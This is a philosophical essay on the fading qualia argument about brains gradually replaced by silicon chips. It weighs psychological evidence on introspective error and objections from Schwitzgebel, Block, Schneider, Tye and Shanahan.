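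To get around the problem, Schwitzgebel gave 21 people, mostly philosophy students, a beeper to wear during ordinary activities. The beeper went off at unpredictable intervals of up to about an hour, and they noted what they had been experiencing just before. Some reported on all their experience, and others only on vision, touch, the far right of the visual field or the left foot. Before denying that they had any visual experience at that moment, most of them considered whether someone who has no visual experience at all could have had exactly the same experience then.

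Eight of the 13 people who reported on vision said they had had visual experience before every beep. The median rate of reported experience was 63 percent for the far right of the visual field and 76.5 percent for touch in general. The four people who reported on their left foot said they had felt it before 16, 18, 80 and 92 percent of the beeps. Eleven of the 21 participants had leaned toward the rich view beforehand and ten toward the sparse view, but these leanings only weakly predicted their reports. All 21 ended up between the two views, and most seemed surprised.

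If their reports are even roughly accurate, people on both sides started out with false beliefs about their own experience. But Schwitzgebel has doubts about the reports. Someone who remembers that there were trees on the left may mistake this for a memory of having *experienced* the trees, and faint experiences may be forgotten within a second. In a 2008 blog post, *consciousness without attention*, he worries that science may never be able to resolve the question.

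### Missing a gorilla

Psychologists have tested more directly what people miss when their attention is elsewhere. In the best-known experiment, *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris 1999), people watched a film of two teams passing basketballs and counted one team's passes. In the most dramatic version, which Simons describes in *Failures of Awareness*, a woman in a gorilla suit walked in among the players, faced the camera, thumped her chest and walked off after nine seconds. Half of the people counting the white team's passes missed her. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means failing to notice something plainly visible because one is attending to something else.

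The term "inattentional blindness" implies that people who miss the gorilla have no experience of her, but they might have seen her and immediately forgotten, or had some idea that something was there but not enough confidence to report it. Schwitzgebel adds that they might have experienced a dark shape in the crowd without recognizing it as a gorilla.

An older version of the film, in which a woman with an umbrella walks through the game, provides some evidence against forgetting. Simons and Chabris report that Becklen and Cervone stopped it at different points. When people saw the whole film, 35 percent noticed her, and when it stopped just after she had left, 33 percent did. When it stopped with her halfway across the court, so that she was in the last image they saw, only 7 percent mentioned her. This last group had less time to notice her, but if they had seen her and forgotten, they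 must have forgotten almost instantly. Rensink (2025), in *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, still lists the choice between blindness and amnesia as an open question.

*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people were being cautious about reporting what they saw. The team included Ian Phillips, who had explained blindsight in a similar way. They ran five experiments with 25,000 people, each of whom was shown the unexpected item only once.

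In one experiment, people saw a cross for a fifth of a second and judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared at one side of the display. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on. Among those 107 people, 64 percent chose the correct side, where guessing would give 50 percent.

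This result doesn't show that all 107 people saw a little of the line. It could also have occurred if about 29 saw it and chose correctly while the other 78 saw nothing and guessed. Nartker and colleagues think that awareness comes in degrees, and they found some support for this in a larger experiment. The 204 people most confident that they had noticed nothing also chose the correct side more often than chance, at a rate equivalent to about 60 percent.

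To measure caution, they also asked people who had been shown nothing unexpected whether they had noticed anything. In the last experiment, which resembles the gorilla film more closely, people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges of a display while, for most of them, an orange or green shape crossed it for five seconds. Of those who had a shape on their screen, 71 percent said they had noticed something. So did 7 percent of those who did not. Converting both rates to standard scores, *z*, gives the group's sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), the same measures as in G.Y.'s case:

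- d′ = *z*(0.71) − *z*(0.073) = 0.55 + 1.45, or about 2.0
- c = −½[*z*(0.71) + *z*(0.073)] = −½(0.55 − 1.45), or about 0.45

Under the same model, a group with this sensitivity but no preference for "no" would have reported the shape 84 percent of the time. That preference therefore explains about 13 of the 29 percentage points of denials.

The people who denied noticing the shape could still pick its color and form slightly better than chance. Their sensitivity corresponds to about 52 percent correct for color and 55 percent for form, and they could not tell which side the shape had been on. Nartker and colleagues tentatively interpret this as weak conscious vision, because unconscious processing could also have guided the guesses. One reviewer judged that they had supported "a modest but important conclusion" about using poor methods to collect reports afterwards.

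Inattentional blindness thus probably includes both missing experience and cautious reporting, with perhaps some forgetting. People who had no experience of the gorilla are right to deny having seen it, while those who experienced it dimly but don't report it understate their experience, as blindsight patients may. Joe differs from both groups because he claims more experience than he has.

### Not noticing a change

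Change blindness, the failure to notice a difference between one view and the next, may seem closer to Joe's situation. In one experiment, a stranger asks a pedestrian for directions. Two people then carry a door between the stranger and the pedestrian, and another person takes the stranger's place behind it. In another, two people in a photograph exchange heads while the viewer's eyes are moving. Simons and Ambinder (2005), in *Change Blindness*, report that half of the observers in such studies missed the change, although most people who have never heard of the phenomenon would confidently expect to notice it.

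Schwitzgebel used such cases against the dancing qualia argument, in which Dave fails to notice his experience changing. The person giving directions is looking at the stranger and talking to them, so this does not seem to be a simple lapse of attention. But Schwitzgebel admits that it is hard to say exactly what the person is attending to. They might be attending to the route or the stranger's questions, and hardly at all to the stranger's face.

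People who miss the change need not lack any experience. They may see both strangers clearly but fail to compare them, perhaps because they remember too little of the first. Some may also suspect a change but be too embarrassed to ask about it. People do overestimate their ability to notice changes, but this is a false prediction about what they would do. It is not a false judgment about their current experience, such as overestimating how vivid either face looks.

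The cases do help explain Joe's judgment that the uniforms look as vivid as they did yesterday. Healthy people can talk to a stranger, lose sight of them for a moment and not notice that someone else has taken their place, so it is less surprising that Joe misses a difference between two days. But in these experiments something hides the moment of change, such as a door or an eye movement. With Chalmers's switch, nothing has to hide the change, and Dave could stare at the apple throughout. The cases also don't help explain Joe's judgment about the sixteen scarves, because he misjudges how they look while they are all in front of him.

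### Color at the edges of vision

The most promising everyday precedent for Joe involves an actual loss of color. In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) gave 160 people virtual reality headsets that showed 360-degree films of real places, such as a symphony rehearsal. They told participants only to look around naturally, and an eye tracker in the headset recorded where they looked.

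Each person explored five scenes for 20 seconds each. The first four were ordinary. The fifth was entirely in color for seven seconds. Over the next five seconds, the color faded everywhere except in a circle around wherever the person was looking, and everything outside the circle stayed gray for the last eight seconds. The size of the circle differed across four groups of 40 people.

| Radius of the colored circle | People who did not notice |
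|---|---:|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

The smallest circle was about the size of a small plate held at arm's length and took up less than 5 percent of the visual field, yet almost a third of the people in that group noticed nothing. After the scene, an experimenter asked participants four questions, starting with whether they had noticed anything strange and ending with whether they had noticed anything different about the colors. The experimenter then returned them to the scene, switched the outer color on and off, and explained what had happened. Everyone could now see the difference, and those who had missed it were astonished.

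This is a lot like fading qualia. Color gradually disappears from most of what a sane, sober person sees, and they carry on as if nothing had happened. But the color disappears from the display, and whether it also disappears from their *experience* depends on how we explain their failure to notice.

| Explanation | How the edges looked | Was the person wrong about their experience? |
|---|---|---|
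| They took a gray experience for a colorful one | Gray | Yes, in the same way as Joe |
| They never experience much color there | Much the same throughout | Yes, if they believed the edges looked colorful |
| The brain supplied the missing color | Colorful | No, only about the display |
| They saw the gray and forgot it | Gray | Not at the time |
| They saw something odd but didn't report it | Gray | No |

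Cohen and colleagues favor a failure of awareness over a failure of memory, because they think it would be surprising if people were aware that color had vanished from over 95 percent of their visual world and then immediately forgot. They also rule out the eye as the cause, because the outer retina has enough color-sensitive cells for people to see the difference once they attend to it.

Caution about saying "yes" is harder to rule out. Nartker and colleagues point out that all four questions asked for a yes or a no, and that someone who has already said "no" may not want to take it back. The last scene lost its outer color for everyone in this experiment, so no group's answers can show how reluctant people were to say "yes". Some people who reported nothing may have vaguely sensed that the scene had become dull.

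The brain may also have supplied some of the color. According to Discover magazine, Cohen and Rubenstein suggested in connection with other experiments that the brain might combine successive glances, each with little color at its edges, into an experience of a fully colored scene. *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision* (Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues, 2026) links awareness of color at the edges with memory of the scene. If memory can make the edges look colorful, people who say they see color everywhere are right about their experience, just as someone who is hallucinating may be right about theirs.

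The observers didn't report a change, but nobody asked them, while the edges were gray, whether the edges looked colorful, so we have to infer what they judged about their experience. If they would have said that the whole scene looked colorful, and it didn't look that way to them, they overestimated their experience, as Joe does. This is the only experiment in this group that could show such an error in healthy people, but it isn't conclusive.

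This difficulty is general. Block (2007), in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, argues that people experience more than they can cognitively access, meaning take in, think about and report. He describes a brain-damaged patient, G.K., who can't report a face on his left when there is also something on his right. When G.K. says he doesn't see the left-hand face, a brain area involved in seeing faces is still almost as active as when he says he does. He might be experiencing the face without being able to report it, or he might not experience it because he lacks access to it. We can't tell which from his reports alone. Block thinks we can by combining evidence from psychology and neuroscience, and that this evidence favors experience without access. If he is right, people have more experience than they can judge, which is the opposite of Joe's problem.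 But the claim also helps an identity theorist, because it supports Block's separation of the machinery of consciousness from the machinery of reporting.

### Mistakes that attention can correct

Unlike Joe, these people can notice what they missed once they pay attention to it. Someone who missed the gorilla will see her if they watch the film again without counting. The absent-minded driver only has to think about the road. All 160 people in the headsets could see the gray edges as soon as an experimenter pointed them out. Joe looks straight at the uniforms with nothing to distract him, and still judges that he sees bright red.

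The principle Chalmers defends allows for mistakes due to distraction, and the people who miss the gorilla are distracted. A precedent for Joe would have to be someone who keeps attending to an experience and remains wrong about it.

One possibility is that only unattended experience fades. Joe would then be like the people in the headsets, with vivid red wherever he was attending and something paler elsewhere. Chalmers considers a similar proposal about color inversion. He grants that someone might not notice if red turned to green at the edge of their visual field. But the green would presumably have to turn back to red as soon as they attended to it. Experience would then depend only on organization at the center of attention, but on something else at the edges. Chalmers finds this asymmetry extremely unsatisfying.

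An identity theorist has a separate reason to reject the proposal. Attention changes what a chip does, but the chip is still silicon. If silicon can't support vivid red at the edge of Joe's vision, attending to the spot won't make the red vivid unless doing so recruits neurons that the surgeon hasn't replaced. So the identity theorist has to accept that some of the experiences Joe attends to have faded too.

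The best reply is that attention corrects ordinary mistakes by changing which information reaches the person's judgment. When the experimenter switched the outer color on and off, different signals reached the observers' eyes, and their brains made more use of those signals because the observers now knew what to look for. Similarly, when someone thinks about their shoes, signals from their feet have more influence on what they think and say.

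Attention affects information in Joe as it does in Dave, because every chip responds to it as the original neuron did. When Joe attends to the uniforms, he receives the same information Dave would have received, and so he reaches the same conclusion. He could learn nothing from that information about his red being pale, so if his experience has faded at all, he can't find out by attending to it. He can't correct himself because of how the thought experiment is set up, so this shouldn't count against him as a second oddity beyond the original mistake.

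Schwitzgebel compares this with a brain in a vat, which a computer supplies with false sensations. We can usually expose a visual illusion by looking again or from another angle, but the brain in the vat can't, because the computer supplies a matching sensation for every angle. This doesn't make the brain irrational, or looking again a bad way to detect ordinary illusions. Similarly, attention could be a good way to correct ordinary mistakes about experience and still be useless to Joe.

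The reply explains why Joe can't correct his mistake, but not how he could make it. The brain in the vat is wrong about things outside it, such as whether there is a tree, and the computer can deceive it because its only contact with trees is through its sensations. Joe, by contrast, is wrong about his own headache. Chalmers can say that attending to a headache is not like receiving a message about something elsewhere, so nothing comes between the headache and Joe's judgment that could mislead him. An identity theorist has to deny this and explain what does come between them.

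Schwitzgebel's original example gives the identity theorist further support, because attention might not correct the mistake. Suppose experience is sparse. Someone who believes it is rich can check their feet, the hum of the traffic and the corner of the room, and will find an experience each time. The more carefully they check, the more convinced they will become. With the beeper, people report on the moment before they checked, which avoids some of this problem but makes them rely on memory. So healthy, rational people may have a large false belief about their own experience that they can't correct by paying attention, and Chalmers can't dismiss it as a passing distraction.

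He can, however, restrict his principle to experiences a person attends to. Joe would still violate it, since he attends to the uniforms and the headache. But the restriction reduces the evidence for the principle. If experience is rich, people attend to only a small part of it at any moment, and we know little about how well they judge the rest. If experience is sparse, people attend to nearly all of it, but those who think it is rich are wrong about how much they experience.

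For attended experience, the everyday evidence still favors Chalmers. Attention did have limits in the peripheral color study. When 20 people deliberately watched for the loss of color, they could on average detect it only if it began within about 37.5 degrees of where they were looking, although the display extended to 45 degrees. But the brain receives less information about color that far out, and their performance suffered as a result, whereas Joe performs perfectly. No healthy person in these experiments concentrates on a mild twinge and keeps judging it to be a severe throb. The nearest everyday case is someone who expects a burn and mistakes a cold sensation for a hot one, but that mistake lasts only a moment.

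## Explanations of the subject's error, 2010 to 2024

An identity theorist can defend fading by explaining how Joe's mistake would arise, even if nobody has ever made it. Schwitzgebel sketched such an explanation in 2010 and developed it over the next fourteen years. A judgment about an experience happens in the brain, so information about the experience has to reach the parts of the brain that make the judgment. Chips that copy neurons would pass on the same information whether or not the experience was there.

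### The same signal from silicon

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, imagines that one small part of the brain does all the introspecting. That part sends queries to others and bases its judgments on the signals they return. Suppose, for simplicity, that Dave's experience of bright red is a state of his visual area.

1. Dave looks at a uniform, and his visual area enters that state.
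2. The introspective part sends the visual area a query.
3. The neurons there respond with a pattern of electrical and chemical signals. Call it S.
4. When S arrives, the introspective part produces the judgment "I see bright red", which is true.
5. A surgeon replaces the visual area with chips, each of which sends out exactly what its neuron would have sent.
6. The next query therefore gets S in response.
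7. The introspective part still consists of neurons, and it produces the same judgment from S as before.
8. If silicon cannot support the experience, the judgment is now false, although every part has done its usual work.

The surgeon could also replace the introspective part, which gives four cases. The table assumes that only neurons can support the experience.

| Visual area | Introspective part | Experience of red | Judgment |
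|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Neurons | Bright | "Bright red", correct |
| Chips | Neurons | Faded or absent | "Bright red", wrong |
| Neurons | Chips | Bright | "Bright red", which fits the experience |
| Chips | Chips | Faded or absent | "Bright red", wrong if it is a judgment at all |

Joe has chips in both parts, so his case is more complicated than any of these. But every component in his brain receives the same input it would have received from neurons.

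Schwitzgebel compares this with looking at a tree. Someone with good eyesight can tell from fifty feet that a tree is green. If the tree were red and a device in front of it converted the red light to green, the person would judge that the tree was green, and nobody would be surprised or blame the person's eyes. Vision is reliable only when the light reaching the eye depends in the usual way on the tree's color. Introspection may similarly be reliable only when the signals reaching the introspective part depend in the usual way on experience.

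Schwitzgebel calls the model a cartoon and doubts that introspection is nearly this tidy, but the explanation requires only that judging an experience is a different process from having it, and that the chips affect the judging exactly as neurons would. It applies when Joe classifies his experience as bright or severe, because he has to compare it with what he has stored from earlier occasions, and chips can keep that comparison the same while the experience changes. It doesn't apply to a judgment that contains the experience, such as "I am having *this*".

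The model is less convincing when the surgeon replaces the introspective part. On one account of introspection, the person experiences whatever that part represents, so changing its material might change the experience directly. Schwitzgebel says that the person would then have no concept or memory suited to noticing the difference, much as someone might blink and fail to notice that a shade of maroon has shifted slightly. This seems right about maroon, since few people have concepts for neighboring shades of it. Joe, however, has concepts of bright and pale and applies them correctly to paint, so his failure to apply them correctly to his experience has to be explained mainly by the signals that reach them.

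The model gives the identity theorist a reason to expect Joe to be mistaken if his experience fades. Chalmers regards Joe's error as a strange breakdown that would need a special cause, but on this model the cause is simply that the chips were designed to copy the neurons' output. The model doesn't show that silicon lacks experience. If the chips do support bright red, S is as accurate as ever and Joe makes no mistake.

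Schwitzgebel's 2026 book *AI and Consciousness* contains a related point about mimicry. Viceroy butterflies have wings like those of the toxic monarch because predators that avoid monarchs then avoid viceroys too. Someone who knows this can't infer from a viceroy's wings that it is toxic, although it may be. Schwitzgebel applies the idea to programs trained to produce humanlike text, but it also applies to the chips in Joe's head. An engineer chooses each chip's outputs so that the rest of the brain will respond as it did to the neuron. That response is therefore poor evidence, either way, about whether whatever else the neuron contributed is still there.

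### Trusting Joe but not Robot

Chalmers wrote his argument for people who are undecided about Robot, but Schwitzgebel thinks they can't use it. Robot says that it sees bright red, and if they believed it, they would need no further argument. Since they don't, they must suspect that a silicon brain could produce this report without the experience. Half of Joe's brain is silicon and works in the same way, so they should suspect his report too. They could extend their trust in Dave or their distrust of Robot toward the middle of the series, and nothing about the series settles how far either should go.

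Chalmers could answer that his argument relies on his principle about rational subjects, not on Joe's testimony, since he knows in advance what Joe will say. The principle covers Joe but not Robot because only Joe is conscious.

This is a fair answer, but it has an odd consequence. Suppose that Dave has a hundred billion neurons and that, if experience fades, it is gone once chips have replaced 80 billion of them. A subject with 80 billion chips then has no experience and can keep claiming to see bright red without violating the principle. A subject with 79 billion chips has a trace of experience, so the principle requires that subject's judgments to be broadly accurate. Yet both subjects reach their judgments by the same steps and from the same signals. There is no reason to expect a trace of experience to make the judgments accurate, just as adding a liter of gasoline to an empty tank would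 not correct a fuel gauge stuck at "full".

Chalmers would conclude that no such subjects exist, because the principle rules them out. People undecided about Robot have no strong reason to follow him. They already allow that the process behind these judgments can produce false ones when experience is absent, so they would need a reason to think that a little experience makes it accurate. The principle implies that it does, but includes no explanation of how.

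Schwitzgebel objects to the argument but thinks, for a different reason, that a functional isomorph probably would be conscious. He argues that the universe probably contains many species that behave in sophisticated ways and have very different structures from ours, and that it would be remarkably lucky if humans were among the few made of the right stuff for consciousness.

### Schneider's chip test

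The philosopher Susan Schneider, in her 2019 book *Artificial You*, turned the replacement story into a practical test. She worried that people might one day transfer their minds to silicon and lose their experience without anyone noticing. In her test, surgeons replace a person's brain one part at a time, and after each step the person checks whether they have lost any experience. If the person reports a loss, the surgeons stop. If the surgeons replace the whole brain and the person never notices a loss, Schneider would conclude that the silicon supports experience.

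Schneider's test differs from Chalmers's thought experiment because its result isn't fixed in advance. She doesn't expect chips to match neurons in every detail, so a person might notice and report a loss. She adds that one failure would prove little, since the engineers might have built a bad chip, and that only a long record of failures would count against silicon itself.

Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that Schneider's test has an "audience problem". People who are already optimistic that silicon can support consciousness don't need the test, and people worried enough to want it should distrust its results for the same reason they distrust the person whose brain is entirely silicon.

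Udell and Schwitzgebel illustrate the problem with thirst. Suppose one region of the brain normally hosts the experience of thirst, and surgeons replace it with a chip that does the region's work. When the introspective part sends its query, it receives much the same signal as before. The person thinks carefully and reports that they still feel thirsty. As far as they can tell, they have introspected properly. A doubter should suspect that the chip is sending the signal without hosting the experience. Schneider had considered "sham" chips designed to cheat the test, and thought them unlikely. Udell and Schwitzgebel reply that an honest engineer who copies the region's work well enough will produce the same result.

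The test has a problem whether or not introspection can be wrong. If a genuinely introspective judgment contains the experience it is about, it can't be wrong, but a person without the experience isn't introspecting, even if they sincerely say the same words. The doubter would then have to establish that the half-replaced person is introspecting, which is as hard as establishing that they have the experience. If introspection can be wrong, the doubter has to rule out an error here. Replacing the parts slowly doesn't help because, as Udell and Schwitzgebel note, people sometimes slide into an error more easily by small steps.

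They still see a use for the test. Some theorists think consciousness requires a particular kind of organization, such as extensive feedback, and worry that a replacement brain might behave normally without it. Replacing the brain part by part, so that each new part has to work with the old ones, could show that the organization has survived. But an identity theorist grants that Robot has the right organization and doubts only that it is made of the right material, so the test can't address that doubt.

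### Two meanings of "functional pathology"

Block agrees with Chalmers that replacing a single neuron would not make experience vanish. He knows of no accepted model of any brain process in which the loss of one neuron has massive effects, because brains work through the joint activity of many cells. So Block accepts that if silicon lacks experience, there could be someone like Joe. He disputes the claim that Joe has "no functional pathology", a phrase he thinks has two meanings.

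- In a purely causal sense, a person is healthy if their parts interact as those of a normal person do. Joe is healthy in this sense because he is Dave's isomorph.
- In a sense that takes experience into account, a person is healthy only if their experiences have their normal effects. An experience of pink normally enables someone to judge that they see pink. Joe's pink experience is followed by the judgment that he sees bright red, so his introspection has failed.

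A pulse oximeter, the clip that nurses put on a patient's finger, shows a similar ambiguity. It estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying from the light that passes through the finger. Blood carrying carbon monoxide absorbs this light much as oxygen-rich blood does, so an ordinary oximeter can show a normal reading for someone with carbon monoxide poisoning. An engineer who tests the device will rightly find nothing wrong with it, and a doctor who relies on it to detect a lack of oxygen will rightly say that it doesn't work for that purpose, but we can't tell from either description whether the patient is well.

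Chalmers needs the causal sense, because in the other sense Joe plainly does have a pathology. The only reason Block can think of for preferring the causal sense is functionalism itself. If function fixed experience, getting the causal relations right would be enough to get introspection right. But Chalmers is arguing for a principle of this kind, so he can't assume it.

Block considers whether Chalmers could avoid the term by listing the conditions that make introspection unreliable, such as distraction and self-deception, and noting that Joe has none of them. The list would have to end with something like "and other conditions that make introspection unreliable". Block thinks having silicon in place of neurons may be one of those conditions, so leaving it off begs the question again. He wants a list based on the mechanisms by which experience produces judgments, which he says we can discover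 only if we "leave the armchair". He thinks clinical cases such as anosognosia suggest that everyday life is a poor guide to what belongs on the list.

The charge of begging the question seems a little too strong. We can define the causal sense of "healthy" without assuming functionalism, just as an engineer can test the oximeter without knowing whether anyone is being poisoned. Chalmers can then present his principle, that subjects who are healthy in this sense judge their experience correctly, as a generalization from known cases, without assuming what he wants to prove. But his argument then depends on whether those cases support a generalization that covers Joe.

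Block considers a theory that he doesn't believe, Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes that help cells keep their shape. Chips have no microtubules, so on this theory Robot has no experience and Joe has less than Dave. Block doubts that Hameroff and Penrose would, or should, give up their theory because of Joe. They could reply that microtubules cause what people say about their experience in every familiar case, and that a robot whose statements have some other cause is no evidence about what causes ours. Block says the same about his own, vaguer view that something in our biology underlies experience, perhaps its electrochemical character.

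His evidence for the importance of chemistry includes a worm, *C. elegans*, in which two long neurons each do two jobs. When something touches the worm harshly, they fire and it escapes. They also help the worm sense the position of its body, by releasing a chemical without firing. The example shows that treating neurons as electrical switches leaves something out. But a true functional isomorph would also have to reproduce the work the chemical does, and the example doesn't show that the chemical matters beyond that work. For an identity theorist, the worm illustrates how much of the chemistry in a nervous system might turn out to be part of what an experience is.

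Although Block appeals to patients who deny their paralysis, he concedes to Chalmers that Joe's error has no familiar precedent, and he doesn't claim that the patients are as badly wrong as Joe. He compares Joe's case to a world Bertrand Russell once imagined, which came into existence moments ago, complete with false traces of a past. If Block texts himself that he has just run out of milk, the text is normally evidence that he used to have some, but in Russell's world it would be misleading, as would every other record. Block says that familiar cases "provide no precedent for such massive unreliability", but that this doesn't make Russell's world impossible. Schwitzgebel quotes the remark as a comment on Joe's introspection. Block thinks Joe seems absurd because the thought experiment keeps everything an observer could see the same while changing the mental states that we normally infer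 from it.

The comparison with Russell's world may worry an identity theorist as much as it helps. It shows that an enormous error is possible, but nobody believes that the world is a few moments old, whereas the identity theorist claims that Joe would exist if surgeons carried out the operation. The identity theorist therefore needs to show more than that Joe's mistake is possible, and the signal model provides some of that support. There is no comparable explanation of why Russell's world would begin with a text about milk in it.

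### Tye's version of the argument

Block also replies to Michael Tye, who defended a version of the fading argument in 2018. Tye finds it very implausible that a fully rational being could be radically mistaken about its own experience. Unlike Chalmers, he doesn't base this on observed cases, and Block counts ten uses of "plausible" and related words in his discussion. Block reports Adam Pautz's point that since Chalmers accepts that fading is logically possible, its never happening would be a fact about our world in particular, and it would be strange to discover such a fact just by thinking. Block considers this a bigger problem for Tye than for Chalmers, who appeals to experience in a broad sense.

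Tye adds an argument about the word "pain", which people now use to pick out a state by how it feels. If Robot feels nothing, Robot must be using the word for something else, so a new concept must have come into use at some point during the replacement. Tye finds this puzzling because nobody introduced one. He concludes that both the concept and the feeling stayed the same.

Block answers that a concept of pain may contain a sample of the feeling, as some accounts of phenomenal concepts suggest. Replacing the neurons would then change the sample and therefore the concept, without anyone having to introduce a new one. Robot's concept would contain a sample of nothing. Block admits that no ordinary concept comes into use this way but doesn't count this against his view, since ordinary concepts don't come into use through brain surgery either.

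### Integrated information and Twin Tononi

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, argues that integrated information theory, like identity theory, implies fading. The theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ, which is roughly how much information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. Feedback among the parts raises Φ. A system in which signals travel only forward has a Φ of zero, even if it produces the same outputs as a system with feedback.

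Tononi and Christof Koch concluded that an ordinary digital computer would have negligible experience even if it simulated a human brain down to the synapses, because each transistor depends on only a few others. Shanahan imagines tiny robots that enter a person's brain and transfer the work of its neurons, one at a time, to a computer outside. As the physical feedback disappears, Φ falls gradually toward zero, and experience should fade with it, though the person keeps talking as before.

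The details of the replacement matter more here than they do for an identity theorist. Integrated information theory doesn't require any particular material. Moon and Pae (2018) observe in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* that the theory allows silicon to be a physical basis for consciousness. If the chips were connected just as Dave's neurons were, the feedback might remain and experience might not fade at all. Shanahan therefore has to replace the connections as well as the cells.

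Shanahan supposes that the person is Tononi, who doesn't know about the procedure. The result, Twin Tononi, still defends the theory and insists that he is conscious. Then someone shows him a scan of his head. He could refuse to believe the scan, deny that he is conscious, or give up the claim that digital simulations lack experience. Tononi and Koch had written that their own consciousness was the one thing they could be absolutely certain of. Twin Tononi would be just as certain of his own, so Shanahan expects him to give up the claim about simulations.

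Shanahan offers the theory's supporters $10,000 to switch to digital neurons, undergo torture, lose all memory of it and switch back. If the theory is right, they would get the money without anyone suffering. Shanahan predicts that no one would agree.

He may be right, but refusing wouldn't show that a person disbelieves the theory. Suppose someone is 95 percent sure that the digital version feels nothing, and would want at least a million dollars to undergo real torture and forget it. They should then want at least $50,000 to accept a 5 percent chance of torture, which is five times the offer. An identity theorist could turn down the money for the same reason and still think Robot probably feels nothing.

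Shanahan's more serious objection is that Φ plays no part in causing people to say that they are conscious. People don't calculate the Φ of their own brains before saying they have a headache. Tononi and Twin Tononi make the same claims through matching chains of causes, so Shanahan can't see why Tononi's claim should be better justified. Moon and Pae also object that experience would then have no use, since a creature without it could do everything we do. An identity theorist can explain how experience affects behavior, because on that view Dave's headache is the neural process N, which helps cause his complaint. But whether the process is made of neurons or silicon makes no difference to what Dave says, so Shanahan's question about justification still needs an answer.

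Shanahan does describe a system that would know the truth about itself. Suppose a machine with a high Φ can calculate the Φ of anything, and calculates its own. It will correctly report a high value. If someone replaces its components with digital ones, it will report a low value, because the system it is measuring has changed.

So far Joe has had the same information as Dave, but a scan of his head would give him more. If he accepts the identity theory and sees that half his neurons are gone, he can infer that his headache is milder than it seems. Similarly, someone who has measured the lines in a visual illusion knows that they are the same length, though one still looks longer. Dave would draw the same conclusion from the same scan, so Joe's inference is consistent with the stipulation that they share an organization. But it does qualify Chalmers's claim that Joe can't get in touch with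 his experience. If the identity theory is true and Joe has reason to believe it, he might do so by learning some neuroscience, though not by attending to the experience.

### Two principles about rational subjects

Chalmers's generalization about healthy subjects has a more cautious competitor.

- *The broad principle:* no conscious, rational subject who is healthy in the causal sense is systematically wrong about their own experience.
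- *The narrow principle:* no such subject is systematically wrong about their own experience if they are, and always have been, made of the same kind of material as human beings.

The broad principle rules out Joe, but the narrow one doesn't apply to him. The narrow principle includes the words "always have been" because of people such as Shanahan's restored Tononi, who has neurons again but may remember a day in silicon as agony even though he felt nothing.

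The broad principle implies the narrow one, so the dispute is over whether only the narrow one is true. Ordinary human cases fit both views equally well, and may not even give much support to the narrow principle. It is hard to check directly whether someone judges their experience correctly, because the judgment is usually our best evidence of what the experience was. There are some indirect checks. A person who contradicts themselves about what they felt at noon must be wrong at least once. We have reason to doubt someone who screams while claiming to feel fine. People who are reliable about chemistry and history may deserve some trust about themselves. But these checks don't distinguish Joe from Dave, because Joe is as consistent as Dave, winces whenever Dave would, and knows as much chemistry.

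Performing the operation wouldn't help either, because we already know what the subject would report. To put this in terms of probability, let E be everything observers could record about the operation.

P(broad | E) / P(only narrow | E) = [P(broad) / P(only narrow)] × [P(E | broad) / P(E | only narrow)]

Both views predict the same recordings, so the last fraction is 1. Someone who begins by thinking the broad principle three times as likely as the alternative should still think so after watching a thousand operations. The patients are in no better position. Each of them has the experience or lacks it, but they end up with the same beliefs about it either way, so they have no evidence to use afterward.

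A similar problem has come up in consciousness science. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) reviews the "substitution argument". According to this argument, if a conscious system's mechanisms can be replaced so that it becomes unconscious but gives the same responses, those mechanisms can't be necessary to explain the data, since the data are the responses. Applied to the identity theory, this would mean that no experiment could show that neurons themselves matter.

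One reply in that literature is that healthy adults can confirm their reports through their own experience, but a substituted system could not. Neither this reply nor Chalmers's appeal to his direct experience of bright red can help an observer decide between the two principles, because a silicon system would make the same claims.

The identity theorist can at least point to *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), which presents the difficulty as a dilemma and argues that functionalist theories face it too. Suppose we replace a program that produces a person's responses with the shortest program that produces the same ones. If a theory now makes a different prediction about experience, its predictions no longer match the reports. If its prediction can never differ as long as the responses stay the same, the theory adds nothing to the reports. Functionalists who care about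 a system's inner organization as well as its behavior face the first problem, as the identity theorist does.

Block has long doubted that we can know whether such beings are conscious. In *Themes in Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, Pautz and Stoljar quote his discussion of Commander Data, an android who resembles us only in the causal relations that common sense recognizes. Block wrote that we have "no conception of a ground of rational belief" that Data is or isn't conscious. Data resembles us much less closely than Robot does, but if we have no such ground in Robot's case either, Block can't claim to know that silicon lacks experience. His objections to Chalmers don't require him to claim this.

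That leaves simplicity, which seems to favor the broad principle because that principle doesn't specify a material. But someone who relies on simplicity could accept organizational invariance without considering Joe, because "the right organization produces experience" is simpler than "the right organization in neurons produces experience". The fading argument would then add little to a preference for simple laws. Schwitzgebel agrees that treating Dave, Joe and Robot alike is more elegant, but the people Chalmers wants to convince suspect that nature is less elegant than this.

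### Whether our own experience has faded

Rejecting the broad principle gives us a reason to doubt our judgments about our own experience. If a rational person can be badly wrong about their experience because of what they are made of, any of us might be such a person. Perhaps neurons produce only faint experience, and we mistake twinges for throbbing headaches.

A brain in a vat is wrong about the world but still right about how things seem to it. If qualia can fade without the subject noticing, people can doubt even how things seem to them, so the identity theorist can't dismiss this doubt as the ordinary skepticism that every philosopher faces.

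Evolution gives us no reason to think we judge our experience correctly, because a creature that does so leaves no more descendants than a functional isomorph that is always wrong. The hypothesis that neurons mislead us is also not especially complicated, so we can't reject it on that ground. It might help to know that nearly all materials support experience, since we would then be unlikely to consist of one that doesn't. Schwitzgebel's point about luck gives some reason to believe this. But if nearly all materials support experience, silicon probably does too, so an identity theorist can't use this reply.

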